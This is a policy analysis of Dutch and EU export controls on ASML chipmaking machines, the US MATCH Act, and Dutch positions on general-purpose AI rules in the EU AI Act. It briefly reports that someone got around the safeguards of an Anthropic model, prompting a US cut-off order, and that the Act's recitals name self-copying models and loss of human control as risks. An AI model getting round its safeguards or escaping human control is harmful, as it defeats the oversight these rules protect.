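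Governments that wanted to slow AI could in principle use the same procedure. They would all have to agree on a commitment with some connection to an export control regime, and these regimes exist to prevent the spread of weapons and dangerous build-ups of arms. Even then, the procedure would not give them a ceiling, because Annex I only requires licences and sets no quotas.

The white paper's other proposals have moved more slowly. The European Commission (2024) promised the recommendation on national lists for that summer but issued it only in 2025. The Commission worked closely with the Council on the text, according to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency. *The EU Commission Recommends Member States' Data Sharing* (Leeson, 2025) describes the recommendation as voluntary standards and guidelines with a mechanism for sharing information. A government can therefore ignore the recommendation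 and still publish a lawful national list.

The Commission had also planned to bring its evaluation of the regulation forward to 2025. According to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, the consultation for the overall evaluation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The regulation originally set the evaluation for 2026 to 2028, so little of the planned time saving remains. An evaluation often comes before a proposal to change the law, but it is not itself a proposal.

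The EU has gone ahead with other economic security measures without taking over export licensing from member states. In June 2026, EUbusiness' *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* reported that the EU was updating its rules on foreign investments that could threaten security. Those rules can affect who buys a European chip company, but they don't govern where it may sell its machines.

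### What The Hague would share

The Dutch cabinet's reply of March 2024 was friendlier to the Commission than its language about national powers might suggest. The cabinet supported better coordination as long as it transferred no powers, and said it would hold the Commission to an earlier promise on that point. Because a white paper is not a legislative proposal, the cabinet defended national responsibility without carrying out the tests in a BNC fiche, its standard procedure for deciding who should have that responsibility.

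For Annex I, the cabinet preferred delegated acts to ordinary legislation, which it considered slow and uncertain. It was willing to use Article 17 for items that Wassenaar had not approved, provided that all 27 governments agreed and each control stayed closely linked to the regimes. Two months later the trade minister told members that this reading of Article 17 would break with existing practice and set a precedent that countries outside the EU would notice. The cabinet did not want EU coordination to be used for emergency fixes. The worry about precedent was reasonable, because if EU governments can bypass a Russian veto, other Wassenaar members may feel freer to bypass the group when it suits them, and confidential technical talks become less useful.

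Members from D66 raised a different objection, asking whether requiring all EU governments to agree would let Hungary block a control on Russia's behalf. The minister replied that the discussion was still at a very early stage and that a common system needed everyone's support. Hungary did not block the 2025 update, but the problem remains because the delegated-act route avoids a veto in Wassenaar by relying on agreement among 27 governments.

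The cabinet also liked the idea of a senior forum, but wanted the Council to lead it. The *Non-paper for improved EU coordination on export controls* suggests meetings at or just below director-general level, chaired by a member state and with no new decision-making powers. D66 would have preferred the Commission to lead. The party now holds the trade ministry, but its minister, Sjoerdsma, has kept to the established Dutch position.

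The most detailed Dutch ideas concern national lists. Before drafting one, a government would send a questionnaire to the member states in the relevant supply chain, explaining the danger and asking how a control would affect their companies. Other member states could become "co-sponsors" and help prepare the list. During drafting, the first government would keep all 27 member states informed, if they could find a secure enough channel. When it published the list, it would share an English translation and its instructions to customs officers, and the others would say whether they intended to act. Afterwards, they would tell the first government how they had briefed their own customs services.

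This could fix much of what the Commission complained about, provided that governments took part. But the Dutch were among those who had acted without first securing partners, and in October 2024 their trade minister announced further national controls in the *Brief van de minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). Those controls later became European, so the Dutch can fairly call this a useful sequence in which one country acts early and the others catch up. The Commission can reply that exporters elsewhere in the EU did not face the same rule for most of a year.

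The Dutch government firmly refuses to give up its power to decide on export licences, although none of the white paper's four formal proposals would have let the Commission grant or refuse an export of ASML machines. The disagreement is about who starts the process of listing an item and whether every government must agree. Dutch ministers may be defending their licensing power because they expect a later proposal to take it away.

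Other governments seem at least as cautious. According to Bora and Rueda, member states limited several of the Commission's plans for harmonisation during the negotiations on the 2021 regulation. They also quote the French and German defence ministers as saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls, but the quote comes from a passage about a joint fighter-jet programme, so the ministers may have meant arms rather than chip machines. According to the Dutch account of the 2024 talks, which is better evidence on dual-use goods, governments were broadly willing to explore Article 17, but a considerable number had reservations about even a partial evaluation of the regulation.

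### Evidence that would settle the argument

Neither side has shown that its system stops more dangerous exports than the other's. The Commission illustrated forum shopping with a hypothetical Spanish exporter, and the Dutch cabinet said in May 2024 that it knew of no actual cases. But only a few national lists existed to evade at the time, and the Dutch government might not learn of a successful evasion.

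Researchers could test the claim using the changes of November 2025, which moved some deposition equipment from the Dutch list to Annex I but left wafer-inspection tools on the Dutch list. Customs data could show whether sales of each product to other member states, and onward exports from there to China, rose after the Dutch order and fell after the Annex I listing. Lithography machines would make a poor test because they are hard to move unnoticed.

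Licensing records would help show whether the EU needs common licensing decisions or only a common control list. If Dutch officials refused a buyer and German officials approved the same buyer for a similar machine, the control could be ineffective even if both countries had identical lists. Repeated cases like this would support common licensing decisions, or at least a duty to consult before approving a sale. If officials nearly always reached the same answer, a common list would be enough, and the Dutch could keep making their own licensing decisions with little disadvantage to anyone else. Researchers would need figures on approvals as well as refusals, by product and destination.

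There is already one piece of evidence against the Commission's argument about foreign pressure, since the newer DUV machines had been on the common list for a year when Sjoerdsma spoke out against the MATCH Act. A common list does not give a Dutch minister the support of the other 26 member states when the US government objects to a particular licence. Common licensing might provide that support, but the EU has not tried it for chip machines.

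The EU's sanctions on Russia, under which governments quickly agreed on export bans in 2022, are the closest thing to a trial of common export controls. The Commission cites them as proof that common action can work. The Dutch cabinet accepts that they were fast and effective but considers the comparison weak, because sanctions punish a particular country's conduct while export licensing is meant to be country-neutral. Officials can also learn little from sanctions about how Brussels would handle ordinary cases, where most buyers are legitimate and the task is to identify the few who are not.

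## The American case for binding the Netherlands to US controls

Many members of the US Congress worry about allies much as the European Commission worries about forum shopping within the EU. If an American company may not sell a tool to a Chinese chip factory but a Dutch or Japanese company may, the factory still gets the tool and the American company loses a customer. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, calls this problem the "allied gap."

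The group was endorsing a bill that would make allies choose between copying American controls and having the US government impose them. The sponsors of the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), argue that AI is changing the military balance and that controls on chip equipment are one of America's best defences. They name five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose advanced chips they consider especially important to China's programme for merging civilian and military technology. Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator leading the effort, also wants to keep China from developing its own chip industry, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). None of the sponsors' stated reasons concerns people losing control of AI.

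The argument is strongest for servicing. Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take a while to hurt them. Without ASML's maintenance, though, the share of usable chips from their existing machines would fall within 12 to 18 months. If Congress wants quick results, it has to restrict servicing and spare parts, which for lithography come mostly from ASML, a Dutch company.

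Some in Washington also doubt that the existing controls work. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of getting around them and said one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). ASML denied it, and Gore-Langton (2026) noted in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that no evidence was public.

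### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting sensitive goods, can apply to a machine made in another country if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, normally more than 25% for a sale to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also apply to a machine with no American parts if its maker used certain American software or technology. A European company that ignores these rules risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers. Losing American supplies would seriously harm ASML, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources for both DUV and EUV machines.

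The US government can also change the threshold. In October 2023 it lowered it from 25% to zero for the older immersion machines that Klever would later put on the Dutch list, if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A single American part was then enough to bring such a machine under US law. But the rule exempted machines from a country with its own control on them. The Netherlands met that condition when it extended its licence requirement in September 2024, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. That December, the US government widened the direct product rule to much more chip equipment but made a similar exception for exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

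So the Dutch kept the decision by adopting a control that Washington wanted. But to qualify for those exceptions, an ally only had to require a licence, and it could still decide who got one. The MATCH Act would also dictate who gets a licence.

### What the MATCH Act would require

As introduced, the bill would impose a countrywide ban on selling some equipment to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban covers equipment that these countries cannot make themselves in sufficient quality or quantity, and it expressly includes all immersion DUV machines. Foreign-owned factories that already existed in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, could still buy them.

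Stricter rules apply wherever a Chinese company makes advanced chips, and to every facility of SMIC, Huawei, three other chipmakers, any Chinese maker of chip equipment, and their partners. Allies would have to refuse these facilities nearly everything that American law can reach, including spare parts for old machines. They would also have to refuse licences for servicing, which the bill defines to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

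US officials would start negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law. Within 60 days they would list the equipment and the factories, and within 90 they would tell Congress which allies had not matched the controls and what incentives might persuade them. Within 150 days they would have to certify that each ally had matched the controls, or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security. They could postpone this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027 to match the controls, or until 28 August with the full postponement.

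After that, the Commerce Department would have to bring the ally's machines under US law. It could control them directly or forbid the use of essential American components in machines for China, which would be easy to enforce against ASML. Replacing the American parts would not avoid the controls, because the bill also covers machines containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes almost every chip. The department could lift its controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later relaxed its own.

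The Netherlands might not be able to comply by itself. The minister could refuse licences for new immersion machines, although refusing all of them would end the case-by-case policy. Servicing is harder to restrict, because EU law seldom requires a licence for repairs to a machine on the common list, and the Dutch government cannot change that law. But a policy with "the same practical effect" would satisfy the bill, and Dutch officials might achieve that by refusing licences for the specially designed parts and software that ASML's engineers need.

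For months the bill seemed unlikely to pass. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version on 22 April, but neither chamber voted on the bill. Then a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips weakened the company's Jensen Huang. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes him as perhaps Washington's most influential opponent of a hard line on China.

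Congressional leaders now plan to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Leaders had not released the text by 4 December, and they expect a final vote before the holiday recess. According to Faisal, negotiators have softened the servicing rules so that ASML would need American permission instead of facing a ban. How much that helps depends on whether the final text still requires officials to refuse permission.

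The law's effect would also depend heavily on President Trump, who according to Reiners wants good relations with China and could decide how strictly to apply it. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative, 葉 reports. ASML would still face the risk that the next president applies the law more strictly.

### The Dutch reply

Dutch ministers have travelled to Washington repeatedly to argue against the bill, and Reiners reports that the royal family has lobbied too. During a visit in June, trade minister Sjoerdsma said that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times. Sjoerdsma also said that the decision belonged to the Dutch because it concerned "the core of our economy and our earning capacity". That argument is odd, since ministers have told the Dutch parliament that licensing serves security and not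 economic ends.

Dutch objections sharpened in November. On the 18th, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the foreign ministry as calling measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Berendsen repeated the point in Beijing a week later, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise the quarrel. The next day, minister Sjoerdsma told members of parliament that the bill went too far and that the cabinet was already preparing for it to pass, Quell reports. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prime minister Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

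In early December, members of the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers. They warned that the US might undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, similarly argues that limits on sales only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster.

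Dassen and Ricketts could both be right, over different periods. Losing ASML's engineers would hurt Chinese factories within a year or two, while Chinese replacements for immersion machines would probably take longer to become available in large numbers. A senator who thinks the next few years will decide the contest over AI can accept a stronger Chinese equipment industry later, but that prospect matters more to a company that expects to be selling lithography machines in 2040.

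Dassen has estimated that a complete servicing ban would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut revenue by about 10% in 2028. China might also penalise ASML under its blocking rules for obeying foreign restrictions.

The Dutch government also has to consider Chinese retaliation. Reiners expects Beijing would not hesitate to make an example of the Netherlands. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen, and carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks.

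Dutch critics could also easily answer Washington by pointing out that Nvidia still sold AI chips to China. That answer would be much weaker if the defence act passed as planned, because another bill in the package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### What the EU could do

The cabinet wants to keep making its own decisions on Dutch licences, but it needs the EU's help to defend them. Sjoerdsma says the government is working closely with the Commission because the bill would affect the whole EU. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, objected publicly on 30 November, saying that allies should settle export controls by consultation. Jetten also criticised the bill in Paris in early December, standing beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

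If persuasion fails, the EU has two laws it could use. The first, the 1996 blocking statute, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would do serious damage, and it can sue to recover losses caused by the foreign law. The Commission can add a law to the annex by delegated act, as it does with items on the common export list. It added American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they cared more about the American market.

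The statute might make ASML's position worse. National authorities enforce it, so Dutch officials could end up punishing ASML for following US rules that the US government would punish it for breaking. European law also cannot force a factory in San Diego to ship a light source.

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments rather than companies. It covers cases in which a non-EU country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The MATCH Act fits this fairly well. But the EU also has to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to reach agreement. American lawyers would cite the military uses of chips on the first point and the bill's 150 days of diplomacy on the second.

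The Commission would investigate and propose a finding of coercion, which the Council could adopt by qualified majority. If talks with the US then failed, a committee of member-state officials would vote on countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, before the Commission could impose them. The Netherlands could request these steps but not order them, and the other governments would have to risk a trade fight with the US for a mostly Dutch company. Reiners thinks a deal is possible if EU countries do more to reduce their dependence on China.

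### Pax Silica

On 23 June 2026, during the same visit to Washington, Sjoerdsma signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The US launched it in December 2025 to reduce reliance on China, and it covers the chain from critical minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. According to Gore-Langton, the Dutch cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would help it convince Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

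The declaration probably does not bind the Netherlands legally, because it is a political statement and the Dutch constitution normally requires parliament to approve a treaty before the country is bound. It also does not set a quota for chip machines or specify which licences Dutch officials should refuse.

Even a non-binding text can breach EU law. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Greece for sending the International Maritime Organization its own proposal on ship security, a field where only the EU could act externally. The proposal was not binding, but by submitting it Greece had started a process that might lead to new international rules. A Dutch minister who negotiated chip export policy with Washington alone would run a similar risk.

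The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica but waited to sign until it could join alongside its European partners. The Commission signed on the same day as the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma explained the delay as good coordination, but waiting was also legally safer. The Commission is limited too, because the Court ruled in 2016 that it needs the Council's approval to sign even a non-binding text with another country on the EU's behalf.

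### The order on two Anthropic models

Eleven days before that signature, an American export control had affected the Netherlands itself. On 12 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic switched off two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an order from the US government under export-control rules. In *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* (2026), two D66 members of parliament put 23 questions to the cabinet. They understood that the cut-off was prompted by someone finding a way around Mythos's safeguards, and believed that only people without US citizenship had lost access.

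State secretary Aerdts told parliament in answers dated 30 June that everyone had lost access to Mythos 5, including Americans, so the order had not put Dutch companies at much of a disadvantage (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*). By then the US government had let about 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies use the model again. The restrictions had ended by the 31 August reply to the D66 members.

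In that reply, Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Washington had given the cabinet no warning and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. The state secretary still considered the direct economic effect of losing one model small, because good alternatives remained, including open models that anyone can download. Future orders might do more harm. Aerdts would not say publicly how the government was preparing for them, but offered to brief members confidentially.

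In response, the cabinet wanted to build more European AI and secure access to other countries' models in the meantime. Aerdts did not call the American order unacceptable or say whether the danger had justified it. The members had also asked how the Netherlands could develop more technology that others depend on, as they depend on ASML. Aerdts answered with plans for competitiveness and did not suggest using ASML as leverage.

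### Limits, or who sets them

The milder reaction in June is consistent with the principle that each country sets its own export controls. On that principle, the US government may restrict Anthropic, an American company, even if that inconveniences Dutch users, and the Dutch government decides on controls for ASML, a Dutch company. The Netherlands has also accepted serious limits on ASML's EUV and DUV sales when its own ministers set them. This record would be hard to explain if the Dutch objected only to limits.

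But ministers' objections to the MATCH Act are not only about sovereignty. "Disproportionate" and "far, far too far" are complaints about how much the bill would restrict, and would apply equally to an identical proposal from Brussels. A government that cared only about who decides could offer to refuse the same exports under its own policy. The Dutch have instead argued that their existing restrictions are enough.

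A worldwide ceiling on EUV machines would remove the complaint about coercion if the Netherlands had helped to negotiate it. But it would strengthen the economic complaint, because it would restrict ASML's sales of its most advanced machines to all its main customers, not just its business in China.

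## Dutch positions on general-purpose AI in the AI Act negotiations

The Netherlands spent three years negotiating with the rest of the EU over AI models, and it came to favour binding rules for the most powerful ones. Ministers wanted Brussels to supervise these models, although they insisted on making their own decisions about export licences for ASML's machines, which are used to make AI chips.

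### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law, in which the rules for an AI system depended mostly on its purpose. The Act would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, would have to manage risks, document their work and allow for human oversight before selling them. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and most other systems would face only voluntary codes. This approach did not suit models that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions, because they have no single purpose, and the Commission proposed no requirements for them.

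The Dutch cabinet gave its first assessment of the proposed AI Act on 31 May 2021 in a BNC fiche, the Tweede Kamer's *Fiche* (2021). It welcomed strict duties for high-risk systems and the idea of the EU setting a world standard. Its main complaint was that the proposal was unclear. The Commission's definition of AI included classical statistics and search methods, so almost any information system might fall under it, and government bodies that built software for their own use could not tell whether they counted as providers. The cabinet also wanted room to adjust the rules as experience with them grew.

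Members of the Dutch parliament submitted their questions that September. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), the VVD asked how the Commission had arrived at compliance costs of about €10,000 for developers of high-risk systems, and the PVV doubted that Dutch regulators had the staff to enforce the law. Two questions from D66 came close to raising the problem of general-purpose AI. The party asked whether the proposed ban on manipulative systems took enough account of a system's actual effects, not just its intended use. It also asked whether companies that supply AI systems would have to inform their customers about the risks.

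Other governments soon raised the subject in the Council, where the presidency passes to a different member state every six months and its holder drafts the compromises. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces the changes. In late 2021 Slovenia proposed leaving general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency extended these in the second half of 2022.

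The Council held 37 discussions and seven written rounds on the Act before agreeing on a text, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, 2023), a presentation by the civil servant who coordinated the Dutch position. Economic affairs minister Micky Adriaansens told parliament in November 2022 that the cabinet intended to accept the text. She wrote in *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022) that the Council had adopted most of what the Netherlands wanted. At Dutch request, the text would require public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI, allow people to complain to a regulator, and require developers of high-risk systems to consider fundamental rights in their risk analysis.

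Adriaansens did not mention general-purpose AI in this account, although the text now contained rules for it, so it is unclear whether Dutch negotiators had helped shape those rules or had simply accepted them. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week after the letter. Six days later, the member states approved the text unanimously, as Adriaansens and van Huffelen reported in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022).

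### Two ways to regulate a model without a purpose

The Council still based the law on what a system is used for, so its rules applied to a general-purpose system if people could use it for a high-risk task. The developer would then face requirements similar to those for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Because these requirements did not fit general-purpose AI exactly, the Commission would later adapt them in an implementing act, a detailed regulation under the main law. A developer could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk use in good faith.

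The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, adding duties for developers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data with a lot of computing power and adaptable to many tasks. Adriaansens later gave the Dutch parliament the example of GPT-4 as the foundation model and ChatGPT as the general-purpose system built on it. Developers of foundation models would have to reduce risks and manage their training data regardless of how their customers used the model.

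Parliament had good reason to start with the developer, who knows the training data and can retrain the model. A small company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model can block some bad answers, but it cannot remove the model's ability to write malicious software. Without rules for the developer, thousands of companies would each have to deal with a fault they had not caused. The Council's exemption was also easy to exploit, because prohibiting a use in the terms of use does not stop a determined customer.

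The Dutch cabinet found a gap in the European Parliament's text. It told the Tweede Kamer in October 2023 that, under this text, a company would become responsible for a new high-risk system only if it substantially modified the original one. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, without technical changes, could escape responsibility. Under the Council's text, the new purpose was enough to make the employer responsible.

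### The Dutch position in October 2023

On 6 October, Adriaansens set out the Dutch priorities for the trilogue in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023). The cabinet wanted developers of general-purpose systems to share essential information with everyone who built on them, not only with companies making high-risk products. It also wanted the Act itself to contain one or more duties for general-purpose systems that were risky in any context. Her examples of such risks were spreading disinformation and writing harmful code.

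In 2022 the cabinet worked for national supervision of the Act, as the Dutch parliament had asked in a motion. By October 2023 it had joined several other member states, which Adriaansens did not name, in calling for European supervision of AI systems with a systemic impact. National regulators would still oversee most uses of AI.

Two weeks later, answering the PVV, the cabinet sounded closer to the Council. It preferred to define general-purpose AI by what people could do with it, because a definition based on the technical model might soon be out of date. It thought developers could meet some of Parliament's requirements, including risk reduction, more effectively for a particular system than for the underlying model. But some complex systems posed risks in any context, and the cabinet wanted requirements for those systems or possibly their models. It suggested mandatory self-regulation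 through codes of conduct, outside audits or checks by regulators as possible ways to do this.

The PVV opposed any restriction, arguing that it would slow innovation and leave Europeans behind. It asked the cabinet to follow Germany, which had circulated a non-paper on the subject in September. The cabinet replied that more transparency would not hold back the large developers and would make innovation easier for the companies that used their models.

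Industry had lobbied the cabinet in the other direction. At a meeting with Dutch officials in August, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft argued that the danger lay mainly in how people applied AI. The participants compared a model to a hammer, which has many uses. The comparison works for many ordinary risks but is weaker for a model that can supply a skill its user lacks, such as writing an effective computer virus.

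### The fight over foundation models

The negotiators seemed to have found a compromise after a trilogue on 24 October. Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for all foundation models, and the Spanish presidency drafted a tiered system. All developers would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits.

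Spain's approach put most of the compliance work on a few companies that could afford it, nearly all of them from outside Europe, and spared smaller developers from a law written with OpenAI in mind. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria for identifying the most powerful models within 18 months of the Act taking effect. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself because it considered the choice too important to delegate.

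The compromise collapsed on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven link the three countries' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, particularly France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors.

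The three governments explained their position in a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, while a code of conduct would cover the models. Developers would publish technical data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias tests. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face penalties only after repeatedly breaking the code.

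The case for their proposal went beyond the interests of two companies. Nobody yet knew how to test a foundation model reliably, so lawmakers risked fixing poor methods in a law that would take years to change, while experts could revise a code much faster. Europe also had few developers of its own, and the fixed costs of compliance would burden a start-up more than Google. The proposal was weak on enforcement, because waiting for repeated breaches is reasonable when a company publishes an incomplete data sheet but less so when one failure could do serious harm.

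The next day, the Commission tried to keep the talks from failing with a text that kept the tiers but eased the obligations. The text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and proposed computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk. Under this proposal, the Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice.

In a letter to parliament on 21 November, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023), Adriaansens and Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, wrote that the Council was divided over foundation models but that the Dutch position was unchanged. They declined to discuss other governments' positions because the negotiations were confidential. D66 then asked about the joint paper and whether the cabinet would stick to the view that self-regulation through codes was not enough.

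The reply of 1 December, which the Tweede Kamer published later that month, is the fullest public statement of the Dutch position. The cabinet wrote that foundation models could carry inherent risks and that the Act should address these through proportionate duties for their developers. It wanted:

- clear definitions that would not soon become outdated;
- transparency from developers of all foundation models;
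- preferably a duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for larger and more complex models that could cause systemic risks, including risks to public safety and human rights;
- strong European supervision.

Codes could spell out the legal requirements, but codes alone were insufficient, and the cabinet would accept them only with firm enforcement.

The cabinet rejected the three governments' main proposal without criticising them by name. Its position was firmer than in October, when it still counted mandatory self-regulation among the options. A code with legal force would fit both statements, so the change was not necessarily a reversal. The Socialist Party had asked about the Commission's compromise but received nearly the same answer as D66, so the cabinet's view of that text is not public. What Dutch diplomats said in the Council's closed meetings is not public either.

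This was the position of a caretaker cabinet, which had resigned in July because its four parties could not agree on asylum policy. The cabinet continued to ask for binding rules even after the PVV, which had wanted to side with Germany, won the election on 22 November.

### What the negotiators agreed

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Ambassadors of all 27 member states, including the Netherlands, endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March in the resolution *De wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (2024), and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Dutch endorsement covered the whole Act, so it does not show the government's view of each rule for general-purpose models.

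The final text, the Parliament and Council's *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of open-source models are largely exempt from the first two unless the model has systemic risk.

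The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it might cause across the EU. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties are set by the Act itself. The Commission can fine a company that breaks them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

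| Position | Duties for every model | More for the most powerful | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction and data management, among others | No separate tier | The Act |
| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | Documentation and copyright compliance | Registration, risk assessment and audits | The Act, with criteria to follow |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Technical data sheets | No separate tier | A code of conduct |
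| Netherlands, December 2023 | Transparency | Preferably risk analysis and reduction | The Act, with codes for details |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Act, with codes for details |

The result is close to what the Dutch had asked for in December. It also met their October request that all companies building on a model get information about it. It closed the gap they had seen in Parliament's text, so an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes responsible for a high-risk system even if it makes no technical changes.

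This does not prove that the Netherlands had much influence. Parliament was pushing in the same direction and could have blocked the law. Adriaansens had told Dutch members in October that individual member states had limited direct influence on a trilogue because the presidency negotiated for all of them.

The Act defines systemic risk more broadly than the Dutch examples had suggested, covering serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its introductory recitals mention help with making chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems keeping a model under human control. The Netherlands therefore endorsed a law that recognises loss of control as a possible danger, although its ministers have not used that danger to justify export controls on chipmaking machines.

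### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. As a compromise between Parliament and the Council, lawmakers put the threshold in the Act, as Parliament had wanted, but let the Commission change it later by delegated act.

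A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25

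This is 3.6 times the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size. The training would take 104 days on 10,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. To stay under the threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer could use at most about 4.2 trillion tokens.

A developer may train a model above the computing-power threshold, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply, but the developer needs no permit to continue training and could use ten times as much computing power for its next model. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities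 or reach justify it.

The proposed treaty against premature superintelligence would instead prohibit training above 10^24 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations. That is nine times the treaty's limit but below the European threshold, so under EU law the developer would normally have only the basic duties.

If the Commission finds that a model poses a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It must decide this for each model individually, as Dutch officials do for each export licence. The Act applies only to models placed on the EU market, so it does not stop a company from training a model in Texas and keeping it out of Europe. Nor does it limit how many chips a company may buy.

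Computing power is also an imperfect measure of risk. Developers keep getting better results from the same number of operations, so a model just below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. The Dutch cabinet was worried in October 2023 that technical definitions would become outdated, but it did not propose a figure of its own in its position that autumn.

### More AI, with European supervision

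In January 2024, between the political deal on the AI Act and the final votes, the Dutch cabinet published a vision on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. It set out four principles for developing and using the technology: it should be safe, be fair, serve human welfare and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The cabinet wanted government and business to keep experimenting responsibly, and it did not propose limits on model size or computing power.

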